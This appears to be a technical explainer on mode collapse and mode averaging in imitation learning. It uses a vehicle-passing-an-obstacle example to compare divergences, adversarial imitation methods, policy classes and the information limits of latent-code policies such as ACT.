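# Mode collapse in imitation learning and how to test whether a learner covers every expert behaviour

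## What an imitation learner does and how it can lose behaviours

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use recordings of an expert doing a task to produce a program that can do the same task. The expert may be a person driving a car, a person guiding a robot arm by remote control, or another program that already does the task well. The approach is useful when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. For example, a formula for good driving is hard to write down, but many people can drive while a computer records what they do.

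But experts usually do a task in more than one way. A *behaviour mode*, or mode, is one of the distinct, valid ways of doing the task that appear in the recordings. A learner may reproduce only some of these modes, which researchers call *mode collapse*. It is easy to miss because everything a collapsed learner does is something the expert also did.

Suppose a vehicle must pass an obstacle in the middle of a road, with equal room on both sides. The expert has no preference and goes left half the time and right the other half. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses almost the same example, with a racing driver.

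### From recordings to a policy

The recordings are called *demonstrations*. Each one is a sequence of states and actions. A state is what the learner can observe at one moment (the vehicle's position and speed, the distance to the obstacle), and an action is what the expert did there (a steering angle). Suppose there are 100 demonstrations, 50 on each side. This set is *balanced* because each mode appears equally often. The runs aren't labelled "left" or "right", so the learner gets only sequences of numbers.

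Training produces a *policy*, a rule that gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for every state. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy samples from its distribution, so it can steer left one time and right the next. A *rollout* is one run of a policy from a starting state to the end of the task.

*Behavioural cloning* is the simplest way to get a policy. It uses ordinary supervised learning to train the policy to match the expert's action in each recorded state. It needs no simulator and no further contact with the expert. Its known weakness is that errors build up. The vehicle drifts slightly from what the expert did, reaches a state that the recordings do not contain, errs more there, and drifts further. Ho and Ermon (2016) write in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that, for this reason, cloning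 tends to succeed only with large amounts of data.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* instead tries to infer what the expert is trying to achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so as to collect more of it. The inverse problem is to find a reward function under which the expert's behaviour comes out best. Reinforcement learning on this *learned reward* then produces a policy. At the obstacle, a sensible learned reward would penalise collisions, reward progress, and rate left and right equally. The policy could still use only one side, since always going left receives the same reward as an even mixture. The variant that Ho and Ermon build on favours the mixture by adding a bonus for the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. If the side is the only choice to make, an even split receives a bonus proportional to log 2 (about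 0.69), and always going left receives none.

*Adversarial imitation learning*, which Ho and Ermon introduced, trains the policy and its source of reward side by side, in a loop:

1. The current policy drives for a while and produces its own state-action pairs.
2. A classifier trains on those pairs mixed with the expert's. Its output D, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that a pair came from the expert.
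3. The policy takes a step of reinforcement learning with the reward −log(1 − D). A pair with D = 0.1 earns about 0.1, one with D = 0.5 about 0.7, and one with D = 0.9 about 2.3.

The loop repeats until, ideally, the classifier can do no better than guess. A policy that always goes left should never get that far, because the classifier could recognise the expert by its right-hand passes. But training often stops short of the ideal, and the usual scores don't show when it has. Ho and Ermon tested their method on nine simulated control tasks and scored each policy with the task's own cost function. At the obstacle, a driver who always goes left would get the same score on such a test as one who uses both sides. Ho and Ermon also used the entropy bonus in only one of the tasks.

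### Four outcomes at the obstacle

Let the trained policy approach the obstacle 100 times. With invented numbers, the possible results look like this:

| Outcome | Passes left | Passes right | Hits the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | 51 | 49 | 0 |
| Unequal shares | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| Mode collapse | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mode averaging | 0 | 0 | 100 |

*Coverage* is the degree to which a learner's rollouts include every demonstrated mode. A learner may produce both modes but in different proportions from the expert, and whether that counts as a failure depends on what the policy is for. It can also be hard to distinguish from collapse, because a policy that goes right once in 500 runs will usually look collapsed in a test of 100.

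*Mode averaging* needs more explanation, because it seems perverse that a learner should do the one thing that the expert never did. Write a left turn as −1, a right turn as +1, and suppose that the policy can only output a single number c for the state in front of the obstacle. If training minimises squared error, the average error over the balanced demonstrations is

½(c + 1)² + ½(c − 1)² = c² + 1.

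This is smallest at c = 0. Driving straight ahead therefore has an error of 1 and crashes, while either safe answer has an error of 2. Ke and colleagues describe the same result for a policy that outputs a bell curve of fixed width. The problem also affects robot arms, which can often reach one point in several separate postures. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that averaging the joint angles can give a posture that matches none of them.

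Averaging gives itself away on the first run. Collapse can pass every test of whether the vehicle got past.

### Two meanings of "mode collapse"

In statistics, a mode is a peak of a probability distribution. The term "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), on which the adversarial method above is modelled. In a GAN, a generator network turns random numbers into outputs such as images, while a classifier is trained to tell them from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), the paper by Goodfellow and colleagues that introduced GANs, already mentions a "Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many different random inputs to the same output. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, for example when a generator's pictures keep showing the same dog from different angles.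 The tutorial also reproduces a toy case in which the target is several clusters of points. The generator produces one cluster at a time and moves to another as the classifier learns to reject it. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) traces the name "mode collapse" to this pattern, in which only some modes of the target appear in the output.

*Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* (Wang, Merel and colleagues, 2017) applies the term to imitation with its meaning unchanged: the policy captures only a subset of the demonstrated behaviours. Other authors use the term differently. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of the field, says that adversarial imitation suffers from mode collapse when demonstrations vary, but then describes a policy that averages over the strategies and produces behaviour matching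 none of them. The vehicle that always goes left has collapsed by Wang and colleagues' definition, while the vehicle that hits the obstacle has collapsed by the survey's.

Below, *mode collapse* means only the loss of demonstrated modes. Blending them is called *mode averaging*, even where a cited author uses another word. *Information Maximizing Curriculum* (2023), on learning varied skills from human demonstrations, also lists avoiding averaging and covering all modes as separate challenges. The main reason to separate them is that a remedy for one can cause the other. Ke and colleagues recommend a training objective (the reverse KL divergence, which penalises doing what the expert does not) because it makes the learner settle on one side of the obstacle instead of driving into it. This avoids averaging, but the learner loses the route on the other side, which is mode collapse.

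Part of the disagreement is about what the vehicle will do, rather than about terminology. Ke and colleagues hold that adversarial imitation tends to blend modes, while Wang and colleagues hold that it tends to drop them.

Both terms describe rollouts, and what happens inside a network can look different. A *diffusion policy* turns random noise into an action in several learned steps. Early on, while the action is still mostly noise, the best prediction is a blend of left and right. This is harmless if later steps separate the two. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, studied this on a task where a robot can turn a block into place in either direction. They computed an ideal version of the procedure directly from the expert's actions, and it still produced both directions about equally often after passing through the blended stage. Most of the networks they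 trained in the standard way collapsed to one direction. Averaging at an intermediate step contributed to that collapse, although the robot need never have received an averaged action.

### Variety in one state and variety over whole routes

Directly in front of the obstacle, steering left and steering right are both correct. Datres and colleagues formalise this by dividing the expert's actions in a given state s into K(s) sets, with a gap between any two of them. K(s) is 1 on an open stretch of road and 2 at the obstacle, with one set for each direction. A state may have several sets because the expert chooses freely between equally good actions, because experts differ in style, or because the expert responded to something that was not recorded. A policy has *state-level variety* if it gives non-negligible probability to more than one of these sets in the same state.

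*Trajectory-level variety* means that, over many rollouts, some whole routes go left and some go right. A policy can have it without any state-level variety. For example, the rule "steer left if the vehicle is at all left of the centre line, otherwise steer right" is deterministic, but if the vehicle starts from 100 scattered positions, about half of the runs will pass on each side, which looks like full coverage. If it instead starts 100 times from the same position, it will pass on the same side every time unless something disturbs it on the way.

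Something like this seems to happen in practice. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated kitchen in which the human demonstrations complete sub-tasks in varying orders. They collected 1,000 rollouts for each of several methods and counted the orders. The orders varied widely for flow policies, which are close relatives of diffusion policies, but they varied about as much when the policies' random input was fixed at zero. Deterministic policies trained by plain regression showed similar variety. Pan and colleagues attribute this to sparse data. Two demonstrations rarely pass through nearly the same state and then diverge, so a policy can fit both by switching sharply between actions as the observation changes. Whatever the explanation, varied routes are poor evidence that a policy has more than one action available in any particular state.

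*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) had earlier distinguished *short-horizon* multimodality, where there are several ways to reach the same immediate goal, from *long-horizon* multimodality, where sub-goals come in no fixed order. Passing the obstacle is a short-horizon example, and the kitchen is a long-horizon one. Both terms apply whether the variety comes from the policy or from its circumstances.

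A policy that varies its actions in a given state can still produce bad routes. If it picks a side at random again every tenth of a second, it may steer left, then right, then left again, and be in the middle of the road when it reaches the obstacle. Chi and colleagues note this jitter in methods that predict each action independently. Their policy predicts a short sequence of future actions at once, called an *action chunk*, which helps the vehicle keep to the side it started on.

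### Whether losing a mode matters

The most obvious risk of losing a behaviour is that the remaining route may be blocked. If a parked lorry fills the left-hand gap, a policy that only ever goes left cannot get past, although its training data showed another way round. Zhang and colleagues give this as a main reason to preserve modes. Covering both routes only partly solves the problem, because a policy that still picks left half the time fails on half of its first attempts. If failed attempts are harmless and each new one is an independent draw, this policy fails n times in a row with probability 1/2ⁿ, while the collapsed policy fails every time. If the first failure is a crash, the policy needs to detect the lorry and choose its route accordingly. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe one such design, in which a separate component selects the strategy based on the current situation, but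 it requires demonstrations labelled by strategy.

Other uses depend on coverage more directly. Suppose the learner stands in for human drivers in a simulator where engineers test another vehicle. If the simulated drivers all pass on the left, the test never includes a driver passing on the right. For this purpose, even unequal shares of left and right passes are a defect. Coverage also matters for later training. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that developers often use behavioural cloning to get a reasonable first policy and then improve it by other methods. When the second stage learns from the policy's own attempts, it gets no experience of a side the policy never tries, even if that side would have been better.

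On the other hand, a vehicle that always passes safely on the left has done what its owner wanted. Pan and colleagues argue that variety is part of the goal in image generation, but that in control any action that leads to success will do, so reproducing the expert's whole distribution may be wasted effort. Ke and colleagues take a similar view of many tasks, and add that learning a separate policy for every mode can be prohibitively slow when there are several. Their case is strongest when the policy cannot represent both sides, as with a single narrow bell curve over steering angles, because the realistic alternative to losing a mode is then to hit the obstacle.

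## Theory: which behaviours each training objective favours

A learner that passes the obstacle only on the left differs from the expert, and so does one that uses both sides but sometimes drives into the obstacle. Training has to treat one of these errors as smaller. Most imitation methods measure the error, explicitly or implicitly, with a *divergence*, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Ke and colleagues argue that the choice of divergence explains which error a learner makes. Their argument works for a policy that cannot copy the expert exactly, but it explains much less about policies that could.

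### Three divergences

The expert produces x with probability p(x), and the learner produces it with probability q(x). x can be an action in one state, a state-action pair or a whole route.

- *Forward KL* is KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)]. The expert's probabilities weight the sum, so the cost is high when the learner rarely does something that the expert does often. It is infinite if the learner never does it.
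- *Reverse KL* is KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log[q(x)/p(x)]. Now the learner's probabilities are the weights, and the cost is infinite if the learner does something that the expert never does.
- *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JS) compares both distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2. It equals ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) and never exceeds log 2, so neither kind of error has an unlimited cost.

All three belong to the family of *f-divergences*, which have the form Σ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)) for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives forward KL, and f(u) = −log u gives reverse KL. The classifier in adversarial imitation also estimates the ratio p/q, since an ideal classifier outputs D = p/(p + q), so one adversarial set-up can serve for many divergences.

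Reverse KL penalises a learner that collapses to a single mode. The dropped modes add nothing to the sum, but the learner has to put their probability on the mode it keeps, which increases that mode's term. If the expert splits evenly between left and right, a learner that always goes left has a reverse KL of log 2, or about 0.69. With K equally common modes, a learner that keeps only one has a reverse KL of log K. *TMPO* (2026), on fine-tuning diffusion models, is therefore a little too strong in stating that a policy can collapse to a single mode under reverse KL without penalty.

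### A worked example

Suppose the expert goes left with probability 0.49, straight with probability 0.02 and right with probability 0.49. Suppose also that the learner is so crude that it has only two settings. The divergences, in nats (the unit that natural logarithms give), are:

| Learner | Left, straight, right | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
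| Spread | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

Only reverse KL gives the collapsed learner a better score than the spread learner. The missing right-hand pass dominates the collapsed learner's forward KL, contributing 0.49 × log(0.49/0.02), or about 1.57. Driving straight dominates the spread learner's reverse KL, contributing about 0.94.

The ranking depends on how often the spread learner crashes. If it drives straight with probability c and otherwise passes equally often on each side, the collapsed learner scores better on reverse KL once c exceeds about 0.30, on JS once c exceeds about 0.49, and on forward KL once c exceeds about 0.74. Forward KL therefore still penalises crashes, but less heavily, relative to missing a side, than the other two do.

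A policy that outputs a single bell curve over steering angles faces the same trade-off. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) analyses this for a target with two peaks. Forward KL has one optimum, centred midway between the peaks and as wide as the whole target. Reverse KL has a local optimum near each peak, about as narrow as the peak. With narrow peaks at −1 and +1, the forward KL optimum has a standard deviation of about 1, and roughly 38% of its steering angles fall within 0.5 of straight ahead (0).

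### Which methods minimise which divergence

Behavioural cloning minimises forward KL. The probability of a route is the product of the starting state's probability, the transition probabilities between states, and the policy's probability for each action. The expert and the learner act in the same environment, so the starting-state and transition terms cancel in the ratio p/q of the expert's probability to the learner's. This leaves the usual cloning loss, which is the average of −log q(a|s) over the expert's recorded steps, plus a constant. If the policy is a bell curve of fixed width, the loss becomes the squared error that sent the vehicle straight ahead.

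Forward KL therefore needs only the demonstrations. Reverse KL averages over what the learner does, so it needs the learner's own rollouts and an estimate of how probable they are under the expert's policy. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes the same requirement for language models, where training on demonstrated answers also minimises forward KL.

Ke and colleagues show that GAIL, the adversarial method of Ho and Ermon, minimises JS divergence when its entropy bonus is removed. They connect DAgger, which asks the expert what to do in states the learner has reached, to total variation, which is half the sum of |p − q|. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) independently reached a similar classification in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*. They also show that AIRL, an adversarial method designed to recover the expert's reward,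 minimises reverse KL. They built FAIRL, a forward-KL counterpart to AIRL, by changing only the formula that turns the classifier's output into a reward.

These adversarial methods compare state-action pairs, so they can miss differences between routes. Ke and colleagues prove that the divergence between average state-action distributions is never larger than the divergence between whole routes, and it can be much smaller. For example, an expert might pass two obstacles in a row either both on the left or both on the right, with equal probability. A learner that picks a side at random at each obstacle also produces left-right and right-left routes, which the expert never takes. If the state at the second obstacle contains no information about the first choice, the two state-action distributions are identical, while the forward KL between routes is log 2.

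### When the choice of divergence makes no difference

All three divergences are zero when the policy copies the expert exactly. They differ only in how they score imperfect copies, so the choice of divergence matters when the policy cannot represent the expert or when training stops short of the optimum.

A small KL divergence in either direction keeps the learner's probabilities close to the expert's. *TMPO* uses Pinsker's inequality to show that if forward KL is below δ, the learner's probability for any behaviour differs from the expert's by at most √(δ/2). At δ = 0.02 the gap is at most 0.1, so the learner takes each side of the obstacle at least 39% of the time. A reverse KL of 0.02 gives the same guarantee, because the gap between two probabilities is the same whichever distribution comes first. The paper nevertheless presents the guarantee as one that reward maximisation, which it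 equates with reverse KL, cannot offer.

Ke and colleagues tested the restricted case. Their smallest problem has one state and three actions, of which the expert picks a and b equally often. The learner can always pick a, always pick b, or use a fixed mixture that mostly picks the bad action c. With each divergence computed exactly, minimising reverse KL selected a single good action, while minimising forward KL or JS selected the mixture. On a three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre square, forward KL and JS led to a policy that heads into the centre, and reverse KL led to one that goes round a single side. These results confirm the arithmetic, but they depend on which policies the set-up allows. In the first problem, no available policy splits its choices evenly between a and b alone. If the mixture picked a and b often enough, even reverse KL would select it.

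*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how large the effect can be in a very simple sequence model, which chooses each symbol from the previous one alone, trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Across eight random starting models, 99.6% of outputs were valid on average, but the forward KL from the intended distribution was 5.86. The model of the same kind with the lowest forward KL, 0.95, covered the intended distribution better, but only 43% of its outputs were valid.

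### Does the divergence explain collapse in adversarial imitation?

In their introduction, Ke and colleagues attribute the blending of modes in adversarial imitation to JS divergence, which they class with forward KL as mode-covering. Wang and colleagues call GAIL "inherently mode-seeking" and count JS among the causes. Ghasemipour and colleagues also describe JS as more mode-seeking than cloning's forward KL. The disagreement is partly about labels. Ke and colleagues later say that JS may fall into either class, depending on the task and on where optimisation starts. The obstacle example supports this, since the JS ranking reverses when the spread learner crashes in about half of its runs.

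None of this would make a flexible policy drop a side. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* makes the same argument about image generators. Adversarial models still produce only a few modes when trained on forward KL. They also often produce fewer modes than the network could represent, although even reverse KL favours as many as the model can represent. The tutorial attributes this to the training procedure. The generator should be optimised against the best possible classifier, which would detect any missing mode. But the two are trained together, and the generator may behave as if the classifier were fixed. It then does best by producing only what the classifier currently rates most realistic.

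Later work on images fits this account. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) trained small networks on data with 1,000 equally common modes. The classic adversarial loss, even when stabilised, reached 693 modes. A loss that compares real and generated images in pairs reached all 1,000, so the networks had enough capacity to cover every mode. However, the new loss also changes what the generator minimises, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

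For imitation, one can check what the reward would do. Take the collapsed driver from the worked example, who goes left 96% of the time, and assume an ideal classifier. With h = log D − log(1 − D), the rewards for the next step of reinforcement learning are:

| Method and divergence | Reward | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL (JS), Ho and Ermon's form | −log(1 − D) | 0.41 | 0.69 | 3.24 |
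| GAIL, variant form | log D | −1.08 | −0.69 | −0.04 |
| AIRL (reverse KL) | h | −0.67 | 0 | 3.20 |
| FAIRL (forward KL) | −h exp(h) | 0.34 | 0 | −78.4 |

Both forms of GAIL, and AIRL, give the highest reward to the missing right-hand pass, so the next step should bring it back. FAIRL minimises the forward KL, the divergence that penalises a missing mode most severely, but its update can make that mode rarer. Its average reward over the driver's own runs is −1.24, exactly minus the forward KL, as the theory requires. But a reinforcement learning step treats the reward for each action as fixed, so a penalty of 78 for going right would make right-hand passes even rarer. Ghasemipour and colleagues observe that this reward severely penalises regions the learner neglects, and think that the policy covers the expert "from outwards to inwards", which would require it to start out broad.

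Another proposed explanation for collapse depends on which form of GAIL's reward is used. *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019) attributes collapse to the generator loss common in practice, which is dominated by reverse KL rather than JS. That loss corresponds to the log D reward in Ghasemipour and colleagues' version of GAIL, not to the −log(1 − D) that Ho and Ermon used. Even with log D, the ideal classifier still gives a higher reward for passing the obstacle on the side the learner is missing.

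In practice, a policy learns only from the runs it tries. If it goes right 2% of the time, a batch of 50 runs has a 36% chance of containing no right-hand pass. If it goes right 0.1% of the time, that chance rises to 95%, so the policy rarely observes the high reward on the right.

Reinforcement learning may also widen small imbalances by itself. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a policy that chooses among outcomes with fixed rewards and follows the exact gradient of its average reward. Let an outcome's *advantage* a be its reward minus the current average. Then, for left and right,

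d/dt log(q_L/q_R) = q_L a_L − q_R a_R.

When the two advantages are equal and positive, the likelier side gets the larger push. If both sides are equally good, the ratio of their probabilities grows much more slowly than the exponential rate given by Sinha and colleagues, who conclude that collapse is inevitable. Suppose a safe pass on either side earns 1 and a crash earns 0. Each side's advantage then equals the crash probability, which shrinks as the policy improves. Starting from 40% left, 35% right and 25% crashes, the equations give about 60% left and 39% right when crashes have fallen to 1%, and about 84% left and 16% right when they have fallen to one in 10,000. The imbalance keeps growing, but ever more slowly. In adversarial imitation, the reward also changes during training, and an accurate classifier would give the overused left side a lower reward. The mechanism should therefore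 matter most when the classifier lags behind the policy.

Wang and colleagues give the classifier a code that summarises one demonstration, so each demonstration gets its own reward function. A policy that settles on one behaviour can then no longer get a high reward under every code. This remedy is consistent with mode collapse coming from a fault in the training loop, though they also justify it using the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

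Imitation experiments provide little direct evidence about what causes collapse. Ghasemipour and colleagues compared cloning, AIRL and FAIRL on four simulated bodies. On one of them, with four demonstrations, AIRL scored about 8,000, FAIRL about 7,900 and cloning below zero, so the direction of KL cannot explain why the adversarial methods beat cloning there. They attribute the difference to matching the states the expert visits. But they measured only returns, and they say that testing the effect of mode-seeking would require experts with several modes. Ke and colleagues' tests on simulated bodies also used experts with a single mode, and training kept getting stuck until they mixed in some of the true task reward. *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation* (2020) later traced problems with their approach to design choices carried over from image generation,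 which work badly when a policy learns by reinforcement learning. On balance, the training procedure is the better explanation for collapse in flexible policies, but support for it comes more from theory and image generators than from imitation experiments.

### A divergence used as a penalty

Developers often train a policy on a reward and add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, such as a cloned one. It is tempting to expect a forward KL penalty to preserve modes and a reverse KL penalty to lose them. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that this doesn't follow, because the penalty also changes which distribution is optimal. With a reverse KL penalty of strength β, the best policy satisfies

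log(q_L/q_R) = log(ref_L/ref_R) + (R_L − R_R)/β,

where R is the reward. If both sides earn the same, the reference policy's ratio survives unchanged, including any imbalance. If a learned reward rates left higher by only 0.05 and β is 0.01, an evenly split reference becomes a policy that goes left about 148 times as often as right. This policy has collapsed because it optimised its objective correctly.

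*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a forward KL penalty also permits collapse once the reward difference is large enough relative to β. But pushing an even split between two behaviours to 99% for one of them takes a reward difference of about 50β under forward KL, compared with about 4.6β under reverse KL. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that work on fine-tuning language models has neglected alternatives to reverse KL as a way to keep outputs varied, and given this gap, that argument may still be partly right.

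### One safe mode, or a mixture that covers them all

Ke and colleagues accept mode collapse if it means the learner avoids the obstacle. They argue that always going left around it is at least predictable and safe, since people have already seen the expert take that route. Which side the learner keeps may depend on initialisation. Ke and colleagues concede that reverse KL is hard to estimate, since the ratio the classifier must learn can grow without limit.

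*Information Maximizing Curriculum* applies the safety argument to each part of a policy but not to the whole. It starts with one simple policy and gives every recorded step a weight. Training alternates between fitting the policy to the weighted steps and raising the weights of steps that the policy already predicts well. As a result, the policy stops fitting data it cannot represent and ignores most of the dataset. The method then combines many such policies, called experts, in a mixture. A penalty discourages each expert from covering steps that another already covers, and an entropy term encourages the mixture to spread its weights over the whole dataset.

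The main test has a simulated robot arm move past six obstacles, with four human demonstrations of each of 24 routes. Entropy here runs from 0, for a single route, to 1, for equal use of all 24:

| Method | Success rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| *Information Maximizing Curriculum* | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Mixture trained by maximum likelihood | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Diffusion model | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Conditional variational autoencoder | 0.85 | 0.47 |

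Maximum likelihood minimises forward KL, so the first two rows come close to comparing objectives on similar mixtures. Coverage is nearly the same, and letting each expert specialise mostly reduces failures. The gap in success is wider when the mixture has only one or five experts, as expected if the choice of divergence matters because the model is restricted. The advantage largely disappears on a block-pushing task with four possible orders. The new method succeeded in 52% of runs there, about the same as the diffusion model, and its entropy from a given starting position was 0.65, lower than the diffusion model's 0.71.

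## Theory: how many behaviours a policy can represent

Whether a policy can copy the expert exactly depends largely on its *policy class*, the form in which it outputs actions. Some classes can represent only one mode in each state. Others can represent many, but the trained policy may use only a few of them.

| Policy class | Output in a given state | Most modes there | Common way of losing modes |
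|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | One action | 1 | Averages them or keeps one |
| Single Gaussian | One bell curve | 1 peak | Spreads over the gap between them or keeps one |
| Mixture of M Gaussians | M weighted bell curves | M | Has too few curves, or leaves some unused |
| Hidden code | An action decoded from a random code | No fixed limit | The code carries too little information |
| Diffusion or flow | An action made from random noise | No fixed limit | The action changes too gradually with the noise |

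### Single predictions and bell curves

A policy that outputs a single prediction can represent only one mode in a given state, and the loss function determines which action it predicts when demonstrations disagree. Squared error leads to the average of the demonstrated actions, which steers into the obstacle. Absolute error leads to the median. With 50 passes on each side, every steering value from −1 to +1 has the same average absolute error of 1, so a crash scores no worse than a safe turn. With 51 passes on the right and 49 on the left, the best value is +1, and the policy collapses to the majority side.

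The median is less safe when the policy predicts an action chunk, because training fits a separate median for each action. Kang (2026) points out in *The Latent That Never Was* that the resulting sequence can be one that no demonstration contains. Suppose a chunk covers three obstacles, and the demonstrations split evenly between left-left-right, left-right-left and right-left-left. Two thirds of them go left at each obstacle, so the policy predicts left-left-left.

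A Gaussian policy outputs a mean and a spread, then samples from the resulting bell curve. As with forward KL above, the best fit to the balanced passes is a wide curve centred on the obstacle. A Gaussian has only one peak, whether or not its action dimensions are correlated. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) instead attributes the single peak to the common simplification of treating the dimensions as independent. Correlation can make two successive steering values tend towards the same side, but the most likely pair is still straight ahead.

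A mixture of Gaussians has several bell curves, each with its own weight, mean and spread. The policy picks a curve at random according to the weights and samples an action from it. One narrow curve on each side solves the obstacle problem. However, the designer must choose the number of curves in advance, and a chunk that covers n obstacles, with a free choice of left or right at each, has 2ⁿ modes. With fewer curves than modes, some curves must span several modes or the policy misses some modes.

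Training can also leave curves unused. It divides the credit for each demonstrated action among the curves, according to how probable each curve makes that action. The gradient for a curve's mean is proportional to its share, so a curve that starts far from all the demonstrations may barely move. *Source-Lifted Flow Matching for Intervenable Multimodal Imitation* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixture to supply the starting points for a flow policy, and guards against such "dead modes" by guaranteeing each component a minimum share of the flow's training signal.

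### How much a hidden code must carry

A policy with a hidden code uses two networks during training. An *encoder* compresses the demonstrated action into a short vector z, the code. A *decoder* reconstructs the action from z and the state. If z records which side the expert took, the decoder can reconstruct the action for that side instead of averaging over the sides.

At deployment there is no demonstration to encode, so the policy draws z from a preset or learned distribution, the *prior*. The training codes therefore have to resemble draws from the prior, and the loss includes a penalty for the difference:

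loss = reconstruction error + β × KL(code distribution for this action ‖ prior).

Researchers call this design a conditional variational autoencoder. Datres and colleagues prove a lower limit on what its code must carry if the decoder is to recover the demonstrated mode. They measure this by the mutual information between action and code, which is how much the code reduces uncertainty about the expert's action once the state is known. The argument has three steps:

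1. With K equally likely modes, the state leaves log K of uncertainty about the mode. This is 0.69 nats for two modes, 1.39 for four and 2.77 for sixteen.
2. The action determines the mode, the encoder computes the code from the action, and the decoder computes its output from the code. Information about the mode can only shrink along this chain.
3. If the output always falls in the demonstrated mode, all log K nats have survived. The code must therefore carry at least log K nats about the action.

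If the decoder misses the demonstrated mode with probability ρ, the requirement falls to log K − H(ρ) − ρ log(K − 1), where H(ρ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ρ. A 10% error rate reduces the requirement to 0.37 nats for two modes and 0.95 nats for four. The requirement is zero when the error rate equals that of random guessing.

The theorem applies to recovery during training, when the encoder has access to the expert's action. In principle, a policy could cover both sides at deployment with an uninformative code, by using z to pick a side at random. Squared error discourages this because driving straight ahead has a lower average loss, whereas under absolute error the two strategies have the same average loss.

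### The limit on β

The penalty also puts an upper limit on the information in the code:

1. The average penalty equals the information in the code plus any mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. It is therefore at least as large as the information.
2. A policy can always ignore the code. Its penalty is then zero, and its loss is some reconstruction error C that does not depend on β.
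3. The best policy has a total loss of at most C. Reconstruction error cannot be negative, so β times the penalty is also at most C.

The code can therefore carry at most C/β nats, so recovering K equally likely modes without error requires β to be at most C/log K. At the obstacle, with absolute error, C is 1 and β can be at most 1.44. If β is 10, recording the side adds 6.9 to the penalty and reduces reconstruction error by at most 1, so the best policy doesn't record it.

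A value of β below the ceiling may still fail. For two of their toy tasks, one with two modes and one with four, Datres and colleagues calculate ceilings of 1.25 and 0.365 when 10% errors are allowed, but their policies already missed the target at β values of about 0.31 and 0.02. One reason is that the proof lets all of C offset the penalty, although some reconstruction error remains even when the code identifies the mode. They therefore also give a practical estimate, (C − R)/D, where R and D are the reconstruction error and penalty of a trial run that does recover the modes. This estimate is about 0.25 for the first task and 0.028 for the second, and they recommend setting β to half of it.

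This limit no longer applies if the penalty compares only the overall distribution of codes with the prior. Codes for left passes can then fill one half of the prior and codes for right passes the other half, without incurring any penalty. This doesn't guarantee coverage, because the decoder may not have learned to produce a valid action for every code drawn from the prior at deployment.

### The case of ACT

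The best-known robot policy with a hidden code is ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers). Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) introduced it for two-armed robots in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*. It predicts 100 successive actions of 14 joint targets each, and its default β is 10. Datres and colleagues conclude that this value probably produces policies with one mode.

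The effect of β = 10 depends on the scale of the loss. ACT averages the reconstruction error over all 1,400 numbers in a chunk but sums the penalty over the dimensions of the code. If it summed both, the equivalent β would be 14,000. In Kang's trained ACT policies, the average error was about 0.09. Taking this as C gives a limit of 0.009 nats at β = 10, far below the 0.69 nats needed to record the choice if every state had two equally likely modes. The requirement is an average over states, so if only 1% of states had such a choice, the requirement would drop to about 0.007 nats, which is within the limit. But recording the choice would still add 6.9 to the loss in each of those states, much more than it could plausibly reduce the reconstruction error there.

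Kang's direct measurements also found the code nearly empty, but they suggest that β is only part of the reason. On ACT's simulated cube-handover task, replacing the sampled code with zeros barely changed the reconstruction error at any tested β from 0.001 to 10. At β = 0.001 the code carried at most about 0.002 nats, well below the two-mode ceiling of about 0.13 nats calculated with the same C. The same test did detect a useful code on PushT, a block-pushing task, where the code reduced the error by 14% at β = 0.01. The handover demonstrations may contain little that the decoder cannot infer from the observation. Kang also made a version of the handover task in which a coin flip decided between a high and a low handover. The code still helped little at β = 0.001 and became consistently useful only at 0.00001.

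ACT has no state-level variety at deployment, whatever the value of β, because Zhao and colleagues set z to zero instead of sampling it. The same observation therefore always gives the same chunk. Lowering β to make the code more informative could even make the policy worse. If left passes have codes near −2 and right passes have codes near +2, the decoder has rarely seen codes near zero. When Kang trained on the coin-flip handovers with no penalty, replacing the sampled code with zero multiplied the early reconstruction error by 3.6.

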